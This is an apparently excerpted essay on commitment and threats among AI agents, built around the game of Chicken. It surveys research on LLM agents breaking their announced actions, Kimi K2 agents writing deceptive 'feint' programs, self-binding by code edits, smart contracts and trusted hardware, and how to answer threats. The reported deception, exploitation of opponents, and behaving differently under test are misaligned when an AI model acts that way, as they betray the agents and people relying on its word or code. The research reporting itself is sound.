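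The Prisoner's Dilemma results were harsher for the opponent. The shaper got 3.96 points per round and left its opponent with 0.10, although the opponent could have secured 1 by always defecting. A Press-Dyson extortion strategy could not do this, because a target who responds well to it always gets at least the mutual-defection payoff. The shaper cooperated often at first, then reduced its cooperation in stages while the opponent kept cooperating. In a stag hunt, a game in which both players do best by cooperating, the same method raised both scores from 1.30 to 3.96.

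The two models could only choose one of two actions each round and could not negotiate. Researchers are also looking for better learning rules for shaping, as in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026). Garcia Segura and colleagues warn that opponents could exploit agents in this way, without having access to them, if the agents keep training on data from their encounters. A developer could remove this source of risk by not training an agent on its encounters with rivals, but the agent might still adapt to a bully within a single long conversation.

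## How could an AI agent bind itself, and what changes if others can read its code?

The shaper in the last experiment won because it updated less often than its opponent, so the opponent did the adapting. An agent that meets its opponent only once has no time to teach it anything, so it has to show in advance that its course is fixed. Announcing what it will do is not enough, but an AI agent may be able to show its commitment in ways that a person cannot, such as by editing its own code.

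### Announcements are not commitments

Language models often announce one action and take another. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 in six games for groups of five. In each of ten rounds, every agent wrote a private plan, announced an action to the group without being bound to it, and then chose what to do after seeing all the announcements.

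How often agents broke their announcements depended heavily on the game. In single-model groups, GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% of its announcements in a game about splitting a restaurant bill, but only 15.3% in a game where the least diligent member determined everyone's reward. Claude's rate ranged from 0% to 61.9% across the games, and Llama's from 10.2% to 98.6%. Where agents broke their word most often, their private plans already contained more than 90% of the breaches.

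The game closest to Chicken was the Volunteer's Dilemma, in which one player must make a sacrifice or everyone loses, and each would rather someone else made it. Claude's 61.9% comes from this game. GPT-5.2 rarely planned its breaches there, but broke its word more often as the game went on, from 10% of the time in the first round to about a third by the fifth.

Believing announcements could lower an agent's earnings. In the bill-splitting game, everyone does better if all order cheap meals, but each agent gains by ordering an expensive one. A single Llama agent among four GPT-5.2 agents earned 0.82 per round while the others earned 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 while they earned 2.62. Llama tended to order cheaply when the others announced that they would, and the others ordered expensive meals anyway. Llama did worse when it spoke last, after hearing everyone else. An agent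 like this might swerve for any driver who claimed to be going straight, although the gaps between models were much smaller in the Volunteer's Dilemma.

In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with either GPT-5.2 or another person. A single chat before play raised people's cooperation with the AI from 49% to 84%. Participants almost always kept their promises to cooperate, but carried out their threats to punish a partner's defection only about half the time.

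A driver who carried out threats half the time would still be dangerous, since B should yield whenever the risk of a crash is above 18%. But unbound drivers would presumably carry out their threats much less than half the time. Punishing a partner in the Prisoner's Dilemma means defecting, which always gives a higher payoff in the current round, while carrying out a threat to crash gives a driver a payoff 9 lower than swerving would.

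### Four ways to bind an AI agent

An agent could delete the part of its code that lets it swerve, or train itself until it always goes straight. If the change also removes any wish to swerve, the agent has no motive to reverse it. B can check a short driving program by reading it, but B would learn little about how a neural network will drive from reading its billions of numbers. B could test a copy instead, though the copy might behave differently in a test than on the road.

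A could also keep an old version of itself and restore it later, or show B one network and run another. Sun and colleagues point out that agents with commercial secrets will probably ask a mediator to vouch for them instead of showing their parameters. The mediator can then take bribes to misreport, because no single agent can prove that the mediator cheated. Cryptography can prove which network produced an output without revealing the network. In 2023 this was feasible for networks the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, but took 10 to 20 times the usual computing time. A proof about one output also doesn't guarantee that A will use the same network for the next.

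Instead of changing itself, A could hand the wheel to a subagent instructed only to go straight, a version of Schelling's tactic of passing the decision to someone else. The commitment is irreversible only if A cannot recall or override the subagent. B can audit a one-line instruction far more easily than it can audit A, but B also needs to know that the subagent controls the car. A simple subagent is easier to check than a sophisticated one, but it may not notice that B's brakes have failed.

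States have tried something similar with nuclear weapons. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes the Soviet system Dead Hand, which used sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one and could not reach the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker, who made the final decision. British prime ministers write "letters of last resort" that tell submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) treats these letters as a commitment that executes itself, provided that the commanders obey. But the letters are secret, so an enemy can only guess at the commitment.

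Smart contracts avoid the secrecy because anyone can inspect them at any time, as *Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) points out. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together, and its creator cannot stop it once it is running. Suppose A deposits money worth 10 in a contract that destroys the deposit if A swerves and otherwise returns it. Swerving in front of an oncoming B would then give A −11, which is worse than crashing.

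The contract controls only the money. It can't steer the car or detect whether A swerved, so someone has to report what A did, and A could bribe that person. A's owner could also secretly promise to refund the deposit, which would undo the commitment without B knowing. Sun and colleagues add that monitoring agents and penalising those who break their word works poorly when the stakes are occasionally enormous. A deposit large enough to deter an agent from breaking its word in ordinary disputes may be too small in an exceptional one.

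Trusted hardware can bind a program more directly. Some chips have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, whose code even the machine's owner cannot read or alter while it runs. The chip can also issue a signed statement of which code is inside, which is called remote attestation. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) reports that Nvidia's Hopper chips can run language models this way with a performance loss of at most 7%.

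The signature proves that a certain program is running in the sealed area, but A could still have another copy elsewhere, or switch the chip off and steer by other means. Researchers have also extracted secrets from such chips by observing their timing and memory use. An attacker who obtained the signing key could forge the statement.

Schlegel and Sun mainly want to use this hardware to prove that an agent has forgotten something. They model it as a pill that erases chosen memories but leaves the taker aware of having taken it. An agent could also commit in advance to forget what it is about to see. B could therefore put on the blindfold described earlier in a way A can verify, although B would still have to do this before A throws away the wheel.

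A can win even if its proof that it is bound has large holes, because B should swerve if it sees more than an 18% chance that A is really bound. The same is true when B is unsure whether A's steering wheel is gone.

A has a more serious problem if B is slow to check A's code. B may be able to read a smart contract in seconds but could need days to study a neural network, and B may bind itself in the meantime. A could publish its code first and lock it in only after B has read it, but that would warn B and give it time to commit first.

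### Are automated threats more believable?

People may find a machine's threat more believable because the consequences wouldn't deter a machine. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this on 800 British adults, who imagined that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft there. Participants read one of two explicit threats of a nuclear strike if NATO did so. President Putin would make the final decision to launch in one version, while an AI system would make it and launch automatically in the other.

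Participants who read about the automated system put the chance of nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher on average. Among them, 20% strongly opposed crossing Russia's line, compared with 10.9% of the others. When an explicit threat, automated or not, replaced the vague warning, the share who thought nuclear use more likely than not rose from 35% to 56%.

Two further experiments, with about 1,060 members of the public and 117 Members of Parliament, left out the statement about who would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz found some advantage for automated threats in all three experiments but call the evidence "somewhat inconsistent". In all three, participants read that intelligence agencies had confirmed the threat, so the experiments tested how people react to a verified commitment. Outside an experiment, whoever makes the threat would first have to convince the adversary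 that the system was switched on.

Members of the public, though not the politicians, also thought automation made an accidental launch more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest this fear could make the threat more effective. However, the target has less reason to comply if a launch may happen anyway.

### Programs that read each other

If agents can read each other's code, each can make its behaviour depend on what it reads. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed this as a program game, in which each player submits a program that can read the other's program before choosing an action. The advantage of this approach, as Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) explain in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, is that the usual idea of a Nash equilibrium applies, because choosing a program is itself a move in a larger game.

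The simplest cooperative program checks whether its opponent is a copy. A version for Chicken would be:

```
if the other program is identical to this one:
    swerve
otherwise:
    go straight
```

If A and B both submit this program, both swerve and get 0. Suppose A submits it and B considers the alternatives:

| B submits | A's program | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| The same program | Swerves | 0 |
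| A different program that swerves | Goes straight | −1 |
| A different program that goes straight | Goes straight | −10 |

Neither A nor B can do better than 0, so mutual swerving is now an equilibrium, unlike in the original game. Each side would regret carrying out its threat to crash, but the threat is credible because neither can intervene once the programs are running.

Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that this equilibrium is fragile because the two programs must match exactly, while AI systems built for different purposes will have different code. Programs that don't match merely defect on each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in Chicken they crash, even if the only difference is a stray comment. B should therefore submit such a program only if it is more than 90% sure of a match. Otherwise it does better to swerve unconditionally and accept −1.

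More tolerant programs respond to what the other program will do instead of how it is written. Some search for a mathematical proof that the other will cooperate. Another, adapted to Chicken, swerves 1% of the time without running a simulation and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its action. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, but every level has a 1% chance of simply swerving. The chain therefore eventually ends in a swerve, which each program above it copies.

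An opponent that always goes straight will crash into this copycat 99% of the time. In the running example, a pair of copycats is not quite an equilibrium, because either driver could gain a few millionths of a point by going straight at random about once in 2,000 games.

### Why transparency doesn't settle who wins

Readable code makes mutual swerving possible, but it also allows much less equal outcomes. Bastianello and Ismail (2021) proved in *Conditional strategy equilibrium* that two players whose actions can depend on each other's can sustain any combination of actions that gives each at least its maximin payoff, the most it can guarantee itself whatever the other does. In Chicken this is −1, because a driver who swerves never gets less. In 2010, Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet proved a similar theorem for a broader class of commitment devices.

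In Chicken, any outcome that gives both drivers at least −1 can be an equilibrium. Each driver submits a program that plays its part in that outcome if the other program does the same, and otherwise goes straight. A driver who submits anything else gets at most −1, so neither gains by deviating. No equilibrium can give a driver less than −1, because that driver would do better by submitting "always swerve".

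Only the crash fails this test among the four outcomes in the table for Chicken. Mutual swerving passes, and so does A going straight every time while B swerves. If the programs can also read a shared random number, they can sustain any mix of the outcomes that pass. For example, A could win three quarters of the time and B one quarter, which gives A an average payoff of 0.5 and B −0.5.

The equilibrium in which B always yields doesn't require programs that read code. If A submits "always straight" and B submits "always swerve", neither can gain by changing programs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) states the general rule that every pure-strategy equilibrium of the original game remains one when each program can read the other in full.

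Even when their programs can read each other, the drivers therefore face the same problem of choosing an equilibrium. Suppose A submits a program that cooperates only if A wins three quarters of the time, and B submits one that requires the same for B. Each program reads the other, correctly determines that it won't cooperate on the required terms, and goes straight, so the drivers crash.

A program game also assumes that both players submit their programs without seeing each other's. If A can publish "always straight" before B chooses, B's best reply is any program that swerves against it. B can prevent this only by first publishing a program that goes straight if A's program goes straight and swerves if A's swerves. A's best reply is then to swerve. But if B can publish first, it can also publish "always straight" and win.

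Learning agents can discover a similar advantage. Sun and colleagues cite experiments in which one agent learned to propose contracts that gave it nearly all the gains from cooperation.

Agents will often know only part of each other's code. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a set of probabilities for which program it is facing. One agent might know, for instance, only which company built the other. In their experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, greater transparency allowed more cooperation in equilibrium. It also led to more cooperation in a model of evolution, in which successful programs become more common.

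The same approach shows how partial transparency could affect a bully in Chicken. Suppose B knows only which developer built A, and that some of that developer's agents are bullies that always go straight, while the rest always swerve. If 5% are bullies, B expects a payoff of 0.45 from going straight and −0.05 from swerving, so it goes straight and crashes whenever A is a bully. If 15% are bullies, B expects −0.65 from going straight and −0.15 from swerving, so it swerves against all of the developer's agents. If bullies made up more than 10% of a developer's agents, they would therefore win every encounter with an opponent like B.

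Some commitment mechanisms don't require agents to reveal their code. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025), each agent proposes an action for itself, sees the others' proposals, and decides whether to commit. The proposals become binding only if everyone commits. Two drivers who both proposed to swerve would commit, because a tie is better than the −0.1 they expect from the mixed equilibrium. If A proposed to go straight and B to swerve, B could decline and leave both free to choose, but this protects B only if A can still steer.

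Agents could also disarm in stages. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a process in which players take turns giving up options, and each verifies the other's last step before taking the next. In Chicken, a driver who gave up "go straight" all at once would let the other driver win. Smaller steps might work, such as ruling out certain probabilities of going straight. If players can rule out individual mixed strategies in this way, careful sequencing can always lead them to cooperate. AI agents might take these steps by locking in their code one line at a time.

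### Threats against other commitments

When each side's commitment can depend on the other's, an agent can threaten to punish the other side for making a commitment, before either has acted. Landis and Schwartzbach illustrate this with the letters of last resort. Suppose an enemy can read the prime minister's letter and has ordered its submarines to attack if the letter calls for retaliation. The prime minister can then either order retaliation and bring on a nuclear war, or forbid it and leave the country defenceless. If the prime minister could have committed first, the same tactic would have worked against the enemy.

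Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach model a smart contract as cutting branches off its owner's part of the game tree. In the version of Chicken where B chooses first, a contract that cuts off A's option to swerve works like throwing away the steering wheel, so A wins despite moving second. Being able to deploy a contract first never hurts an agent, because it can always deploy an empty one that commits it to nothing.

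Landis and Schwartzbach call such manoeuvres Stackelberg attacks, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 analysed the advantage of committing first. They call a game Stackelberg resilient if contracts leave its equilibrium payoffs unchanged, whatever order the players deploy them in. Chicken is not resilient, because whoever deploys first can win. A game in which one agent holds a coin and another can trigger nuclear annihilation is not resilient either. Without contracts, the threat of annihilation is not credible and the first agent keeps its coin, but a contract that triggers annihilation automatically if the first agent keeps the coin forces that agent to hand it over.

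Small differences in the rules can determine whether an attack works. Landis and Schwartzbach compared two escrow systems, which hold a buyer's payment while a sale goes through. In one, the seller can use a contract to make the buyer dispute the delivery of goods that did arrive and lose a deposit. The other is resilient to such attacks. Checking a game for resilience is quick if it has two players who see every move, but can be computationally infeasible otherwise.

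*Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) describes an attack on an auctioneer. Suppose three bidders value an item at 6, 8 and 10, know each other's valuations, and compete for two identical copies. Normally the top two each pay just over 6. But the bidder who values it at 10 can first deploy a contract that bids almost nothing if the other two commit to bidding even less, and otherwise bids just over 6. If they agree, that bidder gets one copy and the other two have equal chances of getting the second.

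| | Ordinary auction | Under the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Bidder who values the item at 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Bidder who values it at 8 | 2 | 4 |
| Bidder who values it at 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Auctioneer's revenue | 12 | 0 |

Both other bidders prefer the lottery, so they comply. If they refused, the attacker would bid as it would have done anyway, whereas a driver in Chicken whose threat failed would crash. Landis and Schwartzbach prove that the attack also works against the auction in which Ethereum users bid for space on the blockchain, if demand isn't too high and valuations are fairly close together. They suggest that such attacks may help to predict how advanced AI systems with internet access will behave.

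Simulation can make a threat effective even if nobody has deployed a contract. Sun and colleagues note that the ability to simulate others encourages cooperation but can also lead to lopsided payoffs. In Chicken, if B runs a copy of A and sees it swerve, B can go straight and win. If the copy goes straight whatever B does, B has to swerve, just as if it had watched A throw out the steering wheel. An agent that expects others to simulate it therefore has a reason to become stubborn, because its stubbornness can influence their choices.

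### What language models did in program games

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had language models read and write programs for two games in which cooperation is at risk. The experiments tested how well the models understood each other's code and whether they tried to exploit it. Neither game was Chicken, so the results don't show whether a model would publish a program that always goes straight.

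The reading test used 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Models had to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and any revealing program names. It was still right 84% of the time when they also scrambled all the other names in the code.

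Errors at this rate would not protect a driver from a bully. Suppose B misreads 12% of the programs that always go straight and 12% of those that don't, and it reads A's program as one that always goes straight. By the same calculation as for misread signals, B should swerve unless it had previously put the chance that A always goes straight below 1 in 67.

In the writing test, copies of Kimi K2, an open-weight model, wrote programs that played each other in ten matches of ten rounds. After each match, each agent saw its opponent's code and wrote a new program. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some agents only to maximise their score, others to do so without deception or exploitation, and a third group to deceive where it helped.

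The agents in the third group tried to exploit weaknesses in their opponents' code more often than the rest. They were also the only ones that regularly wrote feints, programs designed mainly to mislead the reader. They did not score much better than their opponents, but their feints show that relying on code inspection is risky, because an agent that knows others will read its program can write it to mislead them.

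Programs examined their opponents' code most in the first match and much less afterwards. The agents still adapted to what they had seen, mainly by rewriting their own programs between matches. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler and came to resemble tit-for-tat. They grew more complex in the other game, where two players move around a grid collecting coins and can gain by taking coins that belong to the other player. One deceptive agent wrote a program that simulated its opponent's reply to each possible move before choosing one.

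Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average scores to model what would happen if successful types of agent became more common. In the coin game, the agents that maximised their score displaced the other two types. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population could settle on either the cooperative or the deceptive type, depending on its starting mixture.

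## Should an agent refuse to give in to threats?

An agent that always chooses the best response to what others have already done is easy to exploit once they can read its code. Suppose B's program swerves whenever the other driver has thrown away the steering wheel, because swerving gives B −1 and crashing gives it −10. Anyone who reads the program can see that throwing away the wheel in front of B is sure to win. B then gets −1 every time, even though swerving is the better choice in each encounter.

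If B's program always drove on instead, an opponent who had read it would keep the wheel, since committing would guarantee a crash. B would then get 0 if both drivers agreed to swerve, or −0.1 in the mixed equilibrium. But B would lose 10 whenever someone committed anyway.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined people who cannot hide their dispositions from one another. A "threat-fulfiller", who carries out every threat even at a loss, could enslave the others by threatening to destroy everyone. Parfit's answer was to become a "threat-ignorer", because a threat-fulfiller who otherwise looked after his own interests would not threaten someone who was sure to ignore him. Yet Parfit denied that it would be rational to ignore such a threat once someone had made it.

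### Is it rational to keep to a policy that it was rational to adopt?

Philosophers argued about this mainly in connection with nuclear deterrence. Gregory Kavka, in *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, considered a nation that can prevent an attack only by threatening to retaliate. A bluff might leak, so the nation must really intend to retaliate. But it recognises that if the attack came, it would have conclusive moral reasons not to. It seems right for the nation to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out.

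David Lewis (1984), in *Devil's bargains and the real world*, accepted this conclusion. He argued that forming an intention to retaliate and later retaliating are different acts, so one can be right and the other wrong. The puzzle disappears if a bluff would work, if retaliation is automatic, or if retaliating would serve some purpose, such as protecting a reputation. Lewis thought the puzzle had nothing to do with the deterrence the United States actually practised.

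David Gauthier took the opposite view, arguing in 1984 that if it is rational to adopt an intention to retaliate, it is also rational to act on it. Dworkin (1985), in *Nuclear Intentions*, likewise held that if a threat is legitimate, carrying it out needs no separate justification.

Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, defended a similar view of assurances with a story adapted from David Hume. A farmer's crops ripen a week before his neighbour's, and both would do better if they harvested together. But once the neighbour has helped him, the farmer would gain nothing by returning the help, because he is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida. The neighbour knows this, so each harvests alone. Gauthier concluded that the farmer is wrong to judge each act only by its consequences from then on, and should instead choose the best whole course of action available to him. He can't plan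 to give a sincere assurance and then break it, because that plan would make the assurance insincere. His best course is therefore to offer help and then provide it.

Gauthier considered an objector, possibly Parfit, who says that the farmer should instead make himself irrational. In Parfit's own example, a man with a bomb has enslaved the only other person on an island by threatening to blow them both up. The slave visibly becomes a threat-ignorer, which should end his slavery. But the bomber forgets this and demands a coconut. The slave refuses, and both die. Parfit held that it was rational for the slave to acquire this disposition, but irrational to refuse the coconut when he knew what would happen.

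According to the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh, Gauthier's 1984 theory covers both assurances and threats, while his 1994 theory covers only assurances. A farmer who keeps an assurance to return help with the harvest is still better off than if he had harvested alone, whereas someone who carries out a failed threat is worse off than if he had never made it. Refusing to give in to a committed opponent is more like carrying out a failed threat. If B drives on and crashes, B gets −10, but without a policy of refusing, B would have got −1.

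The disagreement matters less for agents that can bind themselves. Parfit and Lewis both accept that it can be rational to acquire a disposition that will later lead to a harmful act. A program that always refuses has no further decision to make, so a designer who agrees with them can still install one. Lewis also considered the objection that an agent can only give itself an intention by giving itself a desire to fulfil it, which would make acting on the intention rational. He replied that the act might satisfy the new desire without serving the agent's desires as a whole. An AI system that rewrote all its goals to fit the new desire would avoid that conflict.

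### The updateless case for refusing

An agent that has not bound itself needs some other reason to refuse. Under causal decision theory, the standard account, an agent picks the act that will cause the best results from now on. So if the other driver has already thrown away the wheel, the agent swerves.

*Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* explains the alternative with an example that goes back to Parfit. You are dying of thirst in the desert when a driver finds you. He is a near-perfect predictor and will take you to the city only if he predicts that you will pay him $1,000 on arrival. He can't force you to pay once you are there, so a causal decision theorist would keep the money. The driver foresees this and leaves them in the desert. The post recommends acting as if you had already made every commitment you would have wanted to make in advance, which here means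 paying the driver.

An updateless agent, like the one Kokotajlo once resolved to be, follows this rule. Martín Soto illustrates this with a coin toss in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*. If the coin lands heads, someone asks you for $100. If it lands tails, they give you $1,000, but only if you would have paid on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses you $100. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying has an expected value of $450 (half of $1,000 minus half of $100), so an updateless agent pays.

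AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares reached similar conclusions with functional decision theory. An agent using this theory chooses the output of its decision procedure that would have the best results, given that anyone who predicts the agent is in effect working out what the same procedure will do. Suppose A can predict B. A will throw away the wheel if it predicts that B's procedure will output "swerve", and keep the wheel if it predicts "drive on". B therefore does better with a procedure that outputs "drive on", even though this will cause a crash if A has committed anyway.

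Yudkowsky has argued that agents race to commit first only if they respond foolishly to a committed opponent. If everyone knows that committing gains nothing, no agent has a reason to rush to do it.

This advice applies to threats but not to what Schelling called warnings. A bank repossesses the houses of people who stop paying their mortgages in order to recover its money, so ignoring its warning would not change its behaviour. Threats and warnings can be hard to tell apart. Mikhail Samin, in *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, suggests that punishment intended only to deter would not work on smarter agents. A reader replied that a state has its own reason to punish, because it wants to deter everyone else. Like the extortionist who faces many targets, a threatener who expects later encounters can have a reason to carry out the threat.

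An agent can refuse threats without adopting a new decision theory. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, Anthony DiGiovanni (2023) points out that a causal decision theorist who foresees threats can commit to refusing them, as long as others will see the commitment in time. Decision theories differ when the agent has made no such commitment and nobody has observed its policy. He argues that refusing then has no obvious advantage, because it can't have influenced anyone.

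### Refusing just often enough

An agent that always refuses to give in to threats suffers large losses if its policy sometimes fails to deter them. In the work of fiction *planecrash*, Yudkowsky proposed a policy with smaller losses, which Samin generalized into a method for responding to threats.

In the ultimatum game, A proposes how to divide 10 and B accepts or rejects. If B rejects, both get nothing. Suppose B thinks 5 each is fair. B could reject every offer below 5, which would give A no reason to ask for more than 5. But if A did ask for more, perhaps because of an honest mistake, both would get nothing. Under Yudkowsky's rule, B accepts a demand for 6 with a probability just under 5/6. A then expects slightly less than 6 × 5/6 = 5, so A can't gain by asking for 6, but they still usually reach a deal.

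| A demands | B accepts with a probability just under | A expects just under | B expects about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% (B always accepts) | 5 (exactly) | 5 |
| 6 | 83% | 5 | 3.3 |
| 7 | 71% | 5 | 2.1 |
| 8 | 63% | 5 | 1.3 |
| 9 | 56% | 5 | 0.6 |

B should go a little further below these limits as the demand rises, so that A does worse the more it asks for. Other rules also deter unfair demands but waste more. One reader suggested accepting with a probability equal to the share on offer. Under that rule, A still does best by proposing an equal split, but B would accept an offer of 4 only 40% of the time instead of 83%.

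The same method works in Chicken. Suppose that both drivers regard mutual swerving as fair, and that A has thrown away the wheel. If B goes straight with probability q, A expects 1 − 11q. This is less than the 0 that A would have got from mutual swerving if

q > 1/11, or about 9.1%

B therefore swerves about ten times in eleven, and A would have done better not to commit. But this policy lowers B's expected payoff against a committed opponent, −1 − 9q, from −1 to about −1.8. If the drivers would otherwise have played the mixed equilibrium, q must be above 10% to make committing worse for A, and B then expects about −1.9.

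Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many opponents respond to B's policy. Suppose some of them commit regardless of what B does, while the rest commit only if they expect to gain from it and otherwise agree to swerve.

| B's policy against a committed driver | B gets from responsive opponents | B gets from opponents who always commit | Better than always swerving if the share who always commit is below |
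|---|---|---|---|
| Always swerve | −1 | −1 | |
| Go straight slightly more than 1/11 of the time | 0 | −1.8 | 55% |
| Always go straight | 0 | −10 | 10% |

Random refusal is therefore much safer than constant refusal in Chicken. It helps less against extortion, where the threatener loses little if a threat fails. In the earlier example, A demands 5 and loses only 2 by doing damage worth 20 to B. B has to refuse more than 5/7 of the time to make the threat unprofitable, and then loses 15.7 on average if A threatens anyway. This is better than always paying if fewer than 32% of extortionists would threaten regardless of B's policy. The limit for constant refusal is 25%, so randomising hardly changes B's position.

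B needs to know A's payoffs to calculate these probabilities. Samin advises a target who knows nothing about them not to give in at all. A refusal also has to be final. If A can make a second offer, it can start by demanding 9, which B accepts about half the time, and propose an equal split if B refuses. A would then average about 7. B could refuse to consider later offers, but it might miss a better deal that A had a legitimate reason to propose. This problem doesn't arise in Chicken, because nobody bargains after a crash.

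### What if the other side committed without knowing?

All of this assumes that A chooses whether to commit in response to B's policy. DiGiovanni objects that A may have committed while expecting a different policy. If B refuses, A will regret the commitment, but it may still have been a good gamble given what A believed at the time.

Suppose half of all drivers always yield to a committed opponent, and the other half go straight 10% of the time. A driver who commits without knowing which kind it will meet crashes in 5% of encounters and has an expected payoff of 0.45. Committing is therefore still profitable, though it would not be against the second kind alone. To deter such a driver, the second kind would have to go straight more than 18% of the time, which would give each of them an expected payoff of about −2.6 against an opponent that committed anyway. When fewer drivers refuse to yield,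 each refuser has to go straight more often to deter opponents who can't tell the two kinds apart, and so does worse against those who commit anyway.

DiGiovanni argues that committing to a fair demand solves the problem only if nearly all agents capable of high-stakes bargaining adopt the same policy, or if the other side chooses its policy in response to yours. He doubts both. Agents may have to make important commitments before they are especially capable. Even if they accept the same decision theory, they may model the situation differently or pay attention to different evidence. You also can't assume that the other side will adapt to you when you have taken care not to adapt to it.

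Samin replies that it doesn't matter when A committed, and that B should respond to what A has done and how A would gain from it, even if A has become like the rock with an ultimatum described earlier.

Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, objected that agents still have an incentive to pass themselves off as part of nature, because you swerve for a boulder rolling towards your car, or for an animal too simple to think about your policy. Samin answered that B should swerve for boulders that nobody sent, but refuse to swerve for those that someone created to influence agents like B. B would then have to find out where the boulder came from, possibly in very little time.

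Another reader saw a symmetry between the two sides. B ignores A's threat so that A will have no reason to make one, but A has the same reason to threaten whatever B's policy is, so that B will have no reason to refuse. Some differences may favour the targets, who could cooperate with one another, but others may favour the threateners.

These disputes are hard to settle because nobody in the discussion could derive the recommended behaviour from a formal theory. When Wei Dai asked whether anyone knew how, a reader recalled Yudkowsky calling it an open problem. Yudkowsky has said elsewhere that he was describing properties a solution should have, without claiming to have derived one from first principles.

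DiGiovanni still expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases. Fair demands are less risky than aggressive ones because a wider range of agents will accept them. But he objects to assuming that agents will always avoid conflict, because some may value winning so highly, or fear conflict so little, that they consider an aggressive demand worth the risk.

### Two updateless drivers can still crash

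Updateless agents avoid some bad commitments because they don't have to commit early. When a situation arises, they can work out what they should have committed to. But the answer depends on their prior, which is what they believed beforehand.

Suppose A and B are both updateless, and each initially thought the other had only a 5% chance of going straight. On that estimate, going straight has an expected payoff of 0.45 and swerving has one of −0.05. Each also sees that if it lets its choice depend on what the other does, the other can exploit this by committing. Both therefore go straight, whatever they later learn, and each gets −10. As DiGiovanni puts it, two such agents are basically back in a game of simultaneous Chicken.

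Soto describes this as a trade-off between learning and strategic strength. A driver who waits to see what the other does can always avoid a crash, but the other can exploit this by going straight. A driver who ignores the other's choice can't be exploited this way, but may crash. The same trade-off applies to thinking about an opponent, as in the race to commit. Soto sees no general rule for deciding which information to act on. An agent could learn everything first and then choose what to use, but if that choice depended on what it had learned, others could exploit that.

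Yudkowsky objected that updateless agents have no reason to fear information, because they can learn whatever they like and then respond as their earlier selves would have wanted. Soto agreed, and said he had exaggerated when he called such agents "scared". But an agent still has to decide how its actions should depend on what it learns, and agents with different priors will decide differently. Two agents can therefore collide even though each follows a policy that looks excellent under its own prior.

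Greater intelligence may not remove this problem. Soto points out that as a program for the board game Go improves, beating a human becomes easier, but beating a copy of itself doesn't, because the copy improves too. More capable agents will find better ways to cooperate, and also better ways to cheat each other out of a slightly larger share. He leaves open which effect will be stronger.

It is also unclear whether updateless agents or agents that respond to what they learn would do better over time. Updateless agents rely heavily on their priors. One that commits to being aggressive because it expects others to yield may gain enormously in a few cases and suffer badly from clashes in the rest. Agents that respond to what they learn avoid these clashes, but may lose most of their resources to opponents that exploit them.

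### When each side has a different idea of what is fair

Random refusal was partly a way for agents to deal with honest disagreements about fairness. Suppose A thinks it is owed 5.5 out of 10, while B thinks A is owed 5. A demands 5.5, and B accepts with a probability just under 5/5.5, or 91%, so they end up in conflict about 9% of the time. On average, A gets just under 5 and B gets about 4.1, so both would do better to split the 10 equally. If A thought it was owed 7 and demanded that, they would end up in conflict about 29% of the time.

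Conflict would become rarer if the two sides gradually adjusted their ideas of fairness, as the children do in Yudkowsky's story. But a stubborn opponent can exploit an agent that adjusts whenever others refuse its demands or keep demanding more. Samin says that adults dealing with true aliens should probably not adjust, and certainly not towards an unequal split. One reader worried that real negotiations involve so many issues that, without any adjustment, the policy could be almost as wasteful as never giving in.

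Yudkowsky had earlier suggested a gentler method, which DiGiovanni also discusses. Each side accepts less than it thinks is fair, provided the other side also gets slightly less than that fair deal would give it. In the example, B will accept any outcome that gives A a little less than 5, and A will accept any that gives B a little less than 4.5. They can therefore settle on just under 5 for A and just under 4.5 for B, which wastes about 0.5. Neither gains by exaggerating what it is owed. Random refusal wastes about 0.9 on average, and B bears the additional loss of about 0.4.

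However, the method works only if both sides agree to use it and the outcomes can be adjusted finely enough. In Chicken, the drivers either crash or don't. DiGiovanni adds that an agent might decline to use the method if it expects its opponent to back down without it. With the method, the opponent would have less to fear from a disagreement, so it might demand more.

Policies that punish unfairness harshly are far more dangerous. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems bind themselves to resist bullying, but they define bullying using different theories of bargaining. One system counts it as bullying to demand more than Nash's 1950 rule allows. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have got.

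Suppose the two systems are dividing 10 units of computing power, but B can use at most 6. Each unit a system can use is worth the same to it, and both get nothing if they fail to agree.

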